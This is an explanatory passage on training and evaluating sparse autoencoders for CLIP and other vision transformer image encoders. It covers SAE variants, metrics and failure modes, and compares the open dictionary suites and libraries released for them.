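# Sparse autoencoders on vision transformers and CLIP image encoders

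## Image encoders and sparse autoencoders

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, which other systems use to sort, search or describe pictures. Two widely used examples are CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023. Both work well, but people can rarely tell what a single number inside them means. To address this problem, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple second network, on the encoder's internal activations, which are the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The SAE rewrites each vector as a short list of active features drawn from a dictionary of thousands. If the method works, each feature responds to something recognisable, such as parrots, stripes or printed text.

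Interest in interpreting CLIP's image encoder is partly practical. The encoder supplies the visual input to larger systems such as LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, so researchers can also use an interpretable feature in the encoder to influence those systems.

### Patches, tokens and the residual stream

Most of these encoders are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, the architecture behind language models, to pieces of an image instead of words. The model first cuts an image of H × W pixels into squares of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 49 patches when P is 32 and 256 patches when P is 14. Model names include the patch size, so ViT-B/32 is the "Base" model with 32-pixel patches and ViT-L/14 is the "Large" model with 14-pixel patches.

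A 32×32-pixel patch with three colour channels is a list of 3,072 numbers. A learned matrix maps that list to a vector called the patch token, whose fixed length D is 768 in the Base model and 1,024 in the Large one. The model adds a learned position vector to each patch token, since nothing else in the sequence records where the patch was in the image. It also puts a CLS token at the front of the sequence, with the same starting value for every image.

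The tokens then go through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model and 24 in the Large. Writing $z_\ell$ for all the tokens after layer ℓ, each layer computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

MSA is attention, the step in which every token takes in information from all the others. MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and LN is a rescaling. The plus sign, which is the important part for SAEs, means that each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. The running total is the residual stream. At any depth of a ViT-B/32, it consists of 50 vectors (49 patches and the CLS token) of 768 numbers each. Most dictionaries for CLIP take these vectors as input.

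The network's output is the CLS token after the last layer, rescaled once more. That token starts out identical for every picture, so all its final information about a particular picture comes from the patch tokens through attention.

### What CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 learn from

The same architecture can learn very different things depending on its training task. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained together on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. The task is matching: given N images and N texts, find which text belongs to which image. Both encoders end in a linear projection into one shared space, and the score of an image I and a text t is the cosine of the angle between their vectors there:

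$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\;\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}.$$

Training raises this score for the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. With the batch of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, that makes more than a billion false pairs at every step. If $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the image and text vectors scaled to length one, and s is a learned scale factor, the image half of the loss is

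$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{e^{\,s\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\,x_i\cdot y_j}},$$

and the text half has the same form with the sum in the denominator running over images. CLIP averages the two.

A model that can match pictures to sentences can classify without further training. For zero-shot classification one puts the name of every candidate class c into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the resulting sentences, and chooses

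$$\arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(I,\ \mathrm{template}(c)\big).$$

On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 object classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% this way. That equals the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures, none of which CLIP used. The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. The template added 1.3 points over bare class names, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. Sentences help partly because class names can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. One can also look for a name for an SAE feature by comparing its direction in the shared space with the vectors of words, though Radford and colleagues did not build the space for this.

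SigLIP keeps CLIP's two encoders and changes the loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every image-text pair as its own yes-or-no question and minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j \log \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(z_{ij}\,(s\,x_i\cdot y_j + \beta)\big),$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one. The learned offset β starts at −10, because nearly all pairs are false and the model would otherwise spend its first steps correcting for that. No term needs the scores of the whole batch, which saves memory. Zhai and colleagues found a large advantage over CLIP's loss for batches below about 16,000 and a shrinking one above, so the gain looks to be mostly one of efficiency. Classification works as in CLIP, by highest score; the usual procedure, as in *BiCLIP* (2026), turns the scores of the candidate classes into probabilities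 with a softmax.

SigLIP combines its patch tokens into one output vector with an attention-pooling layer on top of the network, rather than reading the output from a CLS token. This difference matters when training an SAE. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps this design. It also trains the encoder to support a captioning model and, in the last fifth of training, adds two tasks that involve no text.

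Those two tasks come from the line of work behind DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue in *DINOv2* that captions only approximate what a picture contains, so training on them limits what the encoder retains. They instead train with two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Each receives a different crop of the same image, and the student has to predict the teacher's output for the CLS token. In the second task, some of the student's patches are masked, and it has to predict the teacher's outputs at those positions, which the teacher computes from the unmasked view. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights, so training needs no outside labels. The training set held 142 million images, which an automatic pipeline selected from 1.2 billion for their similarity to several curated collections. DINOv2 has no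 text encoder, so it cannot classify images by class name, and there is no ready way to match a feature inside it to a word.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neuron here means one coordinate of the encoder's activations. Looking at the images that activate a neuron most strongly sometimes makes clear what it represents, but often does not. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a classic vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, show a CLIP neuron for which the images that activate it most range from cellphones to rulers. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

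The usual explanation assumes the linear representation hypothesis, an account of how networks store concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) split it into two claims, that activations decompose into features one can understand independently and that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If feature j has direction $w_j$ and is present with strength $x_j$, the activation is the sum $x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + \dots$. The best-known evidence they cite comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

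In this picture, the directions need not coincide with neurons. In the residual stream, for example, if an invertible matrix is applied to the vectors and undone in the weights that read from them, the model computes the same thing with entirely different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has no privileged basis, and they decline to call its coordinates neurons. Papers on vision SAEs do call them neurons and compare features against them, but these coordinates are a rather weak baseline.

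A second reason for polysemantic neurons, which would apply even where the coordinates are special, is that a network may need to represent more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a tiny network to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far the result carries over to real networks.

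Sparsity makes superposition workable because directions that are not perpendicular interfere only when their features are active together. Two independent features that each appear in 1% of images occur together in one image out of 10,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need their own directions, with less interference.

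How much room is there? For n directions of length one in d dimensions, the largest overlap (the absolute value of the inner product) between any two can never fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}.$$

This lower bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane and about 0.034 for 6,144 directions in the 768 dimensions of a ViT-B. At 0.034 the directions would be nearly perpendicular, but a real network isn't guaranteed to get near the bound.

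*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to illustrate why features must also be sparse to be recovered. Suppose red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on the point (1/3, 0), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. If at most two colours can be present at once, in non-negative amounts, each point corresponds to exactly one combination, but this excludes salmon and white, which need all three. For an idealised model whose features are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that recovery works for up to the order of √d active features in the worst case, with directions spread as evenly as possible, and up to the order of d/log n when the active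 features are random. They also acknowledge that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, an objection that comes up again, more strongly, with DINOv2.

### The sparse autoencoder, with a case worked by hand

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to recover those directions from a large collection of activations. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) credit it to Olshausen and Field, who studied it in 1997 as a model of how the visual cortex codes natural images. Also in 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* and split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Vision researchers then adopted the method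 from this work on language models.

An SAE has two matrices, an encoder $W_{enc}$ and a decoder $W_{dec}$, and a bias vector b that both share. For an activation v of dimension d it computes a code φ(v) with one number per feature, and from the code a reconstruction $\hat v$:

$$\varphi(v) = \sigma\big(W_{enc}^\top (v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{dec}^\top \varphi(v) + b.$$

So the SAE first subtracts b, which can absorb whatever is common to all activations. It then takes the inner product of the remainder with one encoder vector per feature, and σ sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving number by its feature's direction, adds the products up and puts b back. The simplest version uses ReLU for σ, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, and trains both matrices to minimise

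$$\|v-\hat v\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\|\varphi(v)\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) fixes every decoder direction at length one. Without a constraint like this, training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by making them tiny and the directions long.

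The three colour directions, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, make a dictionary small enough to check by hand. In this example, b is zero and the encoder uses the same vectors as the decoder. The activation v = (0.7, 0.52) equals 1 × $w_1$ + 0.6 × $w_2$, so its ideal code is (1, 0.6, 0).

The inner products of v with the three directions are 0.7, 0.1 and −0.8. ReLU sets the negative one to zero, so the code is (0.7, 0.1, 0). The reconstruction is 0.7 $w_1$ + 0.1 $w_2$ = (0.65, 0.09). The error, v minus the reconstruction, is (0.05, 0.43), and its squared length is 0.19. The squared length of v is 0.76, so the SAE has captured three quarters of it.

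The SAE activates the right two features but gets their sizes wrong. The directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ point partly against each other (their inner product is −0.5), so each feature lowers the other's reading: 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.7, and 0.6 − 0.5 × 1 is 0.1. This is a minimal example of interference. Without the ReLU, we could rebuild v exactly by adding up the three directions, each weighted by two thirds of its reading, including the negative one. But every feature would then be on for every input, so we could not use the code to tell which concepts are present.

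A trained SAE has its own encoder vectors, which can do better. Reading $w_1$ with the vector (1, 0.58) and $w_2$ with (0, 1.15) returns exactly 1 and 0.6 in this case. But for a mixture of $w_1$ and $w_3$, reading $w_1$ correctly requires the vector (1, −0.58), and each feature has only one encoder vector. A single-pass encoder can therefore leave an error even with a perfect dictionary, so a poor reconstruction does not by itself show that the dictionary is missing concepts.

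### What the variants change

SAE variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 penalty is meant to turn off unneeded features, but it is also known to shrink the ones that should be on. For example, if a single feature's true strength is 1 and the SAE estimates it as a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, where λ is the penalty weight. This loss is minimized at a = 1 − λ/2, below the true strength.

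TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the K largest activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. The user therefore chooses the sparsity directly. In the colour example, K = 1 leaves only $w_1$ active, at 0.7, and the squared error rises from 0.19 to 0.27.

With a fixed K, a TopK SAE keeps as many features for a patch of blank sky as for a patch full of detail. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch instead, so the number of features can vary between patches. Suppose K is 2 and two patches have candidate activations of 5, 4, 3 and of 2, 1, 0.5. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first patch and 2 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the six, which gives the first patch three features and the second patch one. Because this makes a patch's code depend on the rest of the batch, a fixed threshold has to replace the batch-wide selection after training.

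JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The training loss penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. With a threshold of 0.3 on each feature, the toy code (0.7, 0.1, 0) becomes (0.7, 0, 0).

Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from the nested Russian dolls, change the reconstruction term. They put the features in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary:

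$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M} \big\|\,v-\hat v^{(m)}\big\|,$$

where $\hat v^{(m)}$ uses only the first m features. Pach and colleagues place the cuts at 6.25%, 18.75%, 43.75% and 100% of the dictionary. For 8,192 features these are the first 512, 1,536, 3,584 and then all of them. The small inner group has to cover every image by itself, which favours broad concepts there and leaves the detail to the later groups. Since only the reconstruction term changes, the scheme combines with ReLU or with BatchTopK.

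Matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing, replaces the encoder. At each step it finds the feature direction with the largest inner product with the part of the input not yet explained, then subtracts that feature's contribution. On the colour example it first takes $w_1$ at 0.7, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.52). The best match for the remainder is $w_2$, at 0.45 where the one-pass encoder gave 0.1, and the squared error is now 0.07. A third step returns to $w_1$ and adds 0.225. With more steps, the total coefficients approach the ideal code, 1 and 0.6. Matching pursuit takes longer than an ordinary encoder because its steps must run in sequence, while an ordinary encoder computes all features at once.

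### How to judge a dictionary, and how dictionaries fail

Papers on SAEs report a handful of standard quantities. The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the dimension of the activations. It is 1.5 in the toy case and about 8 for Bricken and colleagues, while Pach and colleagues go from 1 to 64 on CLIP, where 64 means more than 65,000 features for a ViT-L. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. R², or explained variance, is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

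$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i\|v_i-\hat v_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|v_i-\bar v\|^2},$$

with $\bar v$ the mean activation. The two have to go together, because allowing more active features nearly always improves the reconstruction. A dictionary with one feature for the positive half of every axis and one for the negative half would reach an R² of 1 at an expansion factor of 2. It would also only restate the neurons.

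Dead features are those that stay at zero on every input in a large sample. They make a dictionary's nominal size misleading, and they tend to persist because a ReLU that outputs zero passes back no gradient that could revive them. People who train dictionaries for CLIP address this with extra loss terms and careful initialization.

The other failures concern meaning. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list three of them in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several features, so a dictionary might have separate features for poodles, terriers and sheepdogs but none for dogs. In feature composition, concepts that tend to occur together, such as surfers and waves, share one feature.

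Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because more specialised features represent them instead. Suppose a dictionary has a direction for "dog" and another, perpendicular to it, for whatever distinguishes a dalmatian. A picture of a dalmatian then needs both features. If the second feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can represent the picture alone. L0 for that picture drops from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.4, with the same reconstruction, so training favours the merged version. The "dog" feature now responds to every breed except dalmatians. Anyone who uses it to detect dogs, or switches it off to remove dogs from the model's output, will miss dalmatians. The problem doesn't show up in R², which stays the same, or in L0, which improves.

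## The open suites of CLIP dictionaries and how they were trained

Hugo Fry trained one of the first SAEs for a vision transformer on CLIP's ViT-L and released it in 2024. It had a high R², a low L0 and no dead features, but most of its features were meaningless. Later projects reused some of his code and several of his choices.

### Fry's dictionary and its browser

Fry trained his SAE on one vector per image, the CLS token in the residual stream at a late layer. He picked the CLS token because he wanted features about the whole picture, and a late layer because he expected more abstract features there. The images came from ImageNet, so the SAE had only about a million different vectors to learn from. Even for small language models, researchers commonly use a thousand times as many. The SAE had 65,536 features (an expansion factor of 64) and used ReLU with an L1 penalty.

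Fry used ghost gradients to prevent dead features. This extra loss term trains dead features to predict the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It replaces their ReLU with an exponential, whose slope is never zero, so they still receive a gradient.

On 524,288 images, the SAE had an L0 of 26, explained 86% of the variance and had no dead features. But the vast majority of its features fell into one cluster. These features fired rarely and weakly, on images with no class in common, and their encoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, so Fry regards the whole cluster as a single feature. Retraining with 16,384 features gave much the same result. In that dictionary, one image activated 6,458 features (39%), although the average was still about 26.

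Fry attributes this to the training images. ImageNet is much narrower than CLIP's own training data (118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dogs), so a fairly small number of features may be enough to describe what CLIP does on it. This would also explain why CLIP's loss on ImageNet images went down when he replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, even though one would expect a lossy copy to do worse. Fry's preferred explanation is that the SAE kept the directions that vary across ImageNet and dropped the rest, which is useful for other images but only adds noise on these. If so, the lower loss is not evidence that the dictionary captures CLIP in general.

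He also checked whether the features outside the large cluster merely restate neurons in the same layer's MLP, where individual coordinates are meaningful. For each feature, he found the neuron whose output vector had the highest cosine similarity to the feature's encoder vector. Random vectors reach 0.08 to 0.14 in this test. About half the features scored higher, usually by matching fewer than five neurons. Some alignment is expected because the SAE reads the residual stream immediately after that MLP writes to it.

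Fry spent less than a day trying to name the features by comparing their directions with the text vectors of ImageNet class names, and got nothing usable. People can instead use his browser, SAE Explorer, which shows the images that activate each feature most. It also has a game in which the user guesses a picture from its active features alone. The game tests the features better than a gallery of hand-picked ones, because it shows whichever features the picture activates.

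Gytis Daujotas, who worked on CLIP dictionaries at about the same time, trained 81,920 features on 5 million images from LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. About 26% of the features were dead, and about 60 were active on an average image. The explained variance was 65%, lower than in his earlier run on ImageNet. He thinks this is because the LAION images are more varied and harder to compress. A high explained variance on ImageNet may therefore partly reflect how narrow ImageNet is.

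### CLIP-Scope

In 2024, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal released CLIP-Scope, a set of eight dictionaries modelled on Google's Gemma Scope for language models (*CLIP ViT L scope*). The encoder is a ViT-L/14 that the non-profit LAION trained on LAION-2B. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal trained the SAEs on images from the same dataset, which avoids the data mismatch that was a problem for Fry. Each dictionary covers the residual stream at one of layers 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20 and 22, and has 65,536 features with TopK activation (K = 32). The model card gives an expansion factor of 16, but the activations have 1,024 dimensions, so the factor is actually 64, as in Fry's dictionary.

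Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal's recipe differs from Fry's mainly in the choice of tokens. They trained on all 257 tokens of each image, the CLS token and 256 patches, so 4.5 million images gave them 1.2 billion vectors. They first used batch normalisation to bring the activations into a similar range. Explained variance runs from 64% at layer 8 to 76% at layer 2, with no steady trend. Comparisons with other suites are rough because this measure differs slightly from the usual R². They compute a ratio for each token, using the spread of that token's numbers around their own mean, and then average the ratios. In every layer, fewer than 0.1% of features are dead.

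To measure interpretability, they adapted a sorting test from Anthropic. For each of two features, GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, receives a grid of the nine images that most activate it. The model then has to match a new image, which activates only one of the features, to the right grid. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Layer | Explained variance | Features active on the CLS token of at least 10 images | Sorting accuracy |
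|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 0.1% | – |
| 5 | 67% | 0.3% | – |
| 8 | 64% | 1.1% | – |
| 11 | 67% | 4.2% | 73% |
| 14 | 69% | 7.9% | 74% |
| 17 | 73% | 14.8% | 87% |
| 20 | 71% | 20.4% | 91% |
| 22 | 68% | 15.9% | 86% |

The percentages of active features were measured on 500,000 images, using the first 2,048 features of each dictionary. They are tiny in the early layers because the CLS token has picked up little information about the image by then. At layer 2, only two of the 2,048 features were active. The three earliest layers have no sorting score because the test needs 100 active features. Layer 11 has a score even though 4.2% of 2,048 is only about 85 features, so its score is less reliable than the others.

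The same team's announcement, *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, suggests layer 20 as an alternative to layer 22, which earlier work used more often. The team says it has "not demonstrated anything to a high degree of rigor". Layer 20 leads by five points, based on one sample of 100 features per layer. The team estimated the noise by drawing 400 of the 500 results five times, but those draws overlap heavily and omit the larger uncertainty from the choice of features. The rise from the middle layers to the late ones is much larger and more believable. The test also used only the CLS token, so it doesn't cover features that fire on patches, though patches made up 256 of every 257 training vectors.

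### The suite of Joseph and colleagues

Joseph and colleagues trained dictionaries on all 12 layers of a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32. Each dictionary has 49,152 features, an expansion factor of 64. Some use ReLU with an L1 penalty, and others use TopK with K = 64, 128 or 256. They trained with Adam on batches of 4,096 vectors, with a learning rate that rose over the first 200 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. The encoder matrix started as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature initially read from the same direction it wrote to. They too used ghost gradients to deal with dead features.

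They trained general-purpose dictionaries with one pass over ImageNet. They also trained dictionaries for particular tasks, hoping to fill them with features that matter for those tasks. These were trained with two passes over either CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, or Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their later experiments on switching features off, the specialised dictionaries gave no clear advantage over the general ones.

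The results for the L1 dictionaries show why the penalty is hard to choose. These dictionaries were trained on MLP outputs, which each layer's MLP adds to the residual stream. With a penalty of 0.0001, the average token activates 57 features at layer 0, with 89% explained variance, and 417 features at layer 3, with 78%. Lowering the penalty tenfold raises explained variance at layer 3 to 98%, but the average token then activates 1,978 features. Although that is only 4% of the dictionary, it is more than twice the 768 dimensions of the activation itself.

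Joseph and colleagues also measured how much of the model's performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. If $L$ is the original loss, $L_{rec}$ the loss with the reconstruction and $L_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero, the recovered share is

$$\frac{L_0 - L_{rec}}{L_0 - L}.$$

This number depends heavily on how much the loss rises when zeros replace the activations. At layer 0, the reconstruction raises the loss from 3.41 to 3.50, and the recovered share is 90%. At layer 1, it raises the loss from 3.41 to 4.52, an increase over ten times as large, but the recovered share is slightly higher, at 91%. This is because zeros at layer 1 raise the loss to 16.3, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

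The TopK dictionaries have a recovered share of exactly 100% at every layer, including layer 2, where the SAE misses about a third of the variance. This is hard to accept because the original loss in those tests is 6.76, close to the 6.91 loss with zeros, which is also the loss from guessing uniformly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A working CLIP model should have a much lower loss, and in the L1 tests it was 3.41. One possible cause is a missing scale factor, the s in CLIP's loss. Without it, the scores of all classes lie so close together that even a good model has a loss near that of guessing. Whatever the cause, the 100% is weak evidence that these dictionaries preserve CLIP's behaviour. Their explained variance, 68% to 83% at K = 64, is more informative.

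Not all of the downloadable weights follow the published recipe. The model card for one of them, *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, describes a TopK dictionary with K = 64 for the CLS token at layer 11. The image encoder is a ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp, an open collection of image-text pairs, rather than OpenAI's original model. The card lists 110 million training images, which would be 86 passes through ImageNet instead of one. The card for layer 9 lists 123 million. Anyone who follows only the paper may therefore get a different dictionary.

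The layer 11 dictionary explains 84% of the variance and has no dead features. Because 64 of its 49,152 features are active at a time, the average feature fires on one image in 768. The geometric mean of the firing rates, which is closer to the typical feature's rate, is about one in 2,560. So a minority of common features accounts for many of the activations, as expected if some concepts are far more common than others.

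### Which tokens, which layer, which images

| Dictionary | Encoder | Layers | Tokens | Images | Features | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fry | CLIP ViT-L | one late layer | CLS | ImageNet | 65,536 | L1 (L0 of 26) |
| Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal | LAION ViT-L/14 | 8 of 24 | all 257 | 4.5 million from LAION-2B | 65,536 | TopK, K = 32 |
| Joseph and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | all 12 | CLS or all 50 | ImageNet, CelebA, Waterbirds | 49,152 | L1, or TopK with K = 64, 128, 256 |

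A dictionary for the CLS token describes the picture as a whole and takes little compute to train, because each image supplies only one vector. A dictionary for patch tokens can also show where in the picture a concept appears, but it needs many more active features. Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 per patch in their L1 dictionaries, several times as many as in a small language model. The CLS token had few active features in the early layers and many more from about layers 6 and 7 onward, halfway through the network. CLIP-Scope likewise found that CLS features begin to appear in large numbers around the middle.

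Both teams noticed that the centre of an image is harder to encode than the edges. In CLIP-Scope, where every token gets exactly 32 features, the reconstruction error is larger for central patches. In the L1 dictionaries of Joseph and colleagues, where the number of features per token can vary, central patches activate more features. Both teams suspect that the centre holds more information, and Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal point to foreground objects, which photographers tend to place in the middle.

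The choice of layer also depends on what the user wants to do with the dictionary. An SAE can describe the patch tokens after the last layer, but CLIP's output comes from the CLS token alone, so editing the patch tokens there cannot change CLIP's prediction. To influence the prediction through patches, the user has to edit them at an earlier layer, where attention can still carry the change into the CLS token.

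ImageNet is convenient, and its labels make results easy to compare. But the experience of Fry and Daujotas suggests that it inflates R² and leaves many features with nothing to represent. The natural fix is to use images like those the encoder saw in training, as CLIP-Scope did.

### L1, a fixed K, and attempts to do better

With L1, the user sets a penalty and finds out afterwards how many features are active. That number can vary sevenfold between layers, as the ViT-B/32 results show. TopK fixes the number in advance, but it has to be the same for every input. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2025), Zaigrajew and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a single number.

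Their method, the Matryoshka SAE or MSAE, nests groups of features like the Matryoshka SAEs that Pach and colleagues use, but the features in each group vary from image to image instead of being fixed. It applies TopK several times to the same activations, with a growing K. If K takes the values 1, 2 and 4, for example, the SAE reconstructs the image vector from the strongest feature alone, from the two strongest, and from the four strongest, and training adds up the three errors. The strongest feature therefore has to give a usable rough description by itself, while weaker ones add detail. The errors can count equally, or the ones for small K can count more.

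The MSAE works on CLIP's final image vectors in the shared space (768 numbers for the ViT-L/14 and 512 for the ViT-B/16), not on the residual stream. This makes it easier to compare a feature with the vector of a word, the step where Fry got stuck. Zaigrajew and colleagues report a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity than ReLU or TopK, with more than 90% of the variance explained while about 80% of the features are at zero. That level of sparsity is modest, because if a fifth of the features are active and the expansion factor is 5 or more, the code has at least as many active numbers as the original vector. TopK dictionaries like CLIP-Scope, with 32 active features out of 65,536, are several hundred times sparser, though they reconstruct less of the input.

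More recently, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, went back to adding a penalty, this time on top of TopK. They argue that plain TopK has a gap in its training. Features that just miss the cut for an image contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so nothing discourages them from responding moderately to all kinds of images. Let $a^{(i)}$ be the activations for image i before the selection, and $z^{(i)}$ the ones that TopK keeps. The first penalty is the sum of everything TopK discards:

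$$R_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|\mu \odot (a^{(i)} - z^{(i)})\big\|_1 .$$

Here μ is a mask that restricts the penalty to features that TopK selects for at least one image in the batch. Without the mask, the penalty would push unused features further towards zero, with nothing to counteract it, and more features would die. For each image, the penalty excludes the features that TopK selects, so the method avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes.

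The second penalty divides the sum of the activations by their length. If $u_j$ is the activation of feature j on one image, after the same mask, the penalty for that image is

$$\frac{\sum_j u_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}},$$

and training averages it over the batch.

The square of this ratio is a rough count of how many features matter. For activations of 5, 4 and 3 it is 2.9, and for 5, 4 and 0 it is 2.0. Doubling all the activations leaves the ratio unchanged, so the SAE can't lower it by shrinking them all equally.

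Jacquier and colleagues tested both penalties on dictionaries of 8,192 features for the image embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14, SigLIP 2 and a ViT that learned from labelled images. They averaged each result over three training runs. Their main measure is a monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that activate a feature resemble each other. The results for CLIP on ImageNet were:

| K | R² of plain TopK | Score, plain TopK | Score, first penalty | Score, second penalty |
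|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.775 | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| 64 | 0.824 | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| 128 | 0.873 | 0.424 | 0.444 | 0.432 |

Neither penalty changed R² by more than 0.002 here. In the plain columns, a larger K improves reconstruction but makes features less coherent, as usual. With the first penalty, K = 64 gives a slightly higher score and better reconstruction than plain TopK at K = 32. At K = 128 the penalty no longer offsets the effect of the extra active features. The score gains are larger on the ViT trained with labels, from 0.346 to 0.474 at K = 32, and very small on SigLIP 2, from 0.586 to 0.594.

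These improvements are modest, and Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to raise this same score on separate validation images. They therefore added a check based on labels. For CLIP at K = 32, the share of a feature's activating images that belong to its most common ImageNet class rose from 22% to 28% with the first penalty. This supports the main result, but a good feature for stripes would score badly on this check, since it should respond to zebras, tigers and shirts alike.

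A TopK dictionary usually reconstructs worse if the user keeps a different number of features than in training. The second penalty reduces this drop in quality by concentrating the information in fewer features, but it tends to leave slightly more features dead.

In the same experiments, the method also worked on a newer encoder, SigLIP 2, with the pooled output vector in place of the CLS token. With plain TopK at K = 32, the R² on ImageNet was 0.774 for SigLIP 2, almost identical to CLIP's. On Open Images, a more varied set, R² dropped for both encoders, to 0.685 and 0.700. Daujotas saw the same pattern on LAION-2B.

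### Libraries for a newcomer

The quickest ways to look at existing dictionaries are Fry's browser, which needs no programming, and the Python package `clipscope`, which loads any of the eight CLIP-Scope dictionaries in a few lines of code.

Prisma, the toolkit from Joseph's group, is broader. It gives access to the internal activations of more than 75 vision and video transformers and comes with over 80 trained SAEs. Besides SAEs, it can train transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input through sparse features, and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers. Both help researchers study how features in one layer produce features in the next. Prisma also includes tools for this kind of circuit analysis, along with teaching material.

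Three other libraries suit people who want to train their own SAEs. Stevens and colleagues published saev with *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. It covers the whole process for vision transformers, from recording activations to viewing the finished features. Overcomplete, which Thomas Fel started, is also aimed at vision. It includes several SAE variants and older dictionary learning methods, such as non-negative matrix factorisation, so it is useful for testing whether an SAE is needed at all. The dictionary_learning library comes from research on language models and has training code for most SAE variants, including TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. To use it on an image encoder, users have to supply the activations themselves.

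## What single features respond to in CLIP

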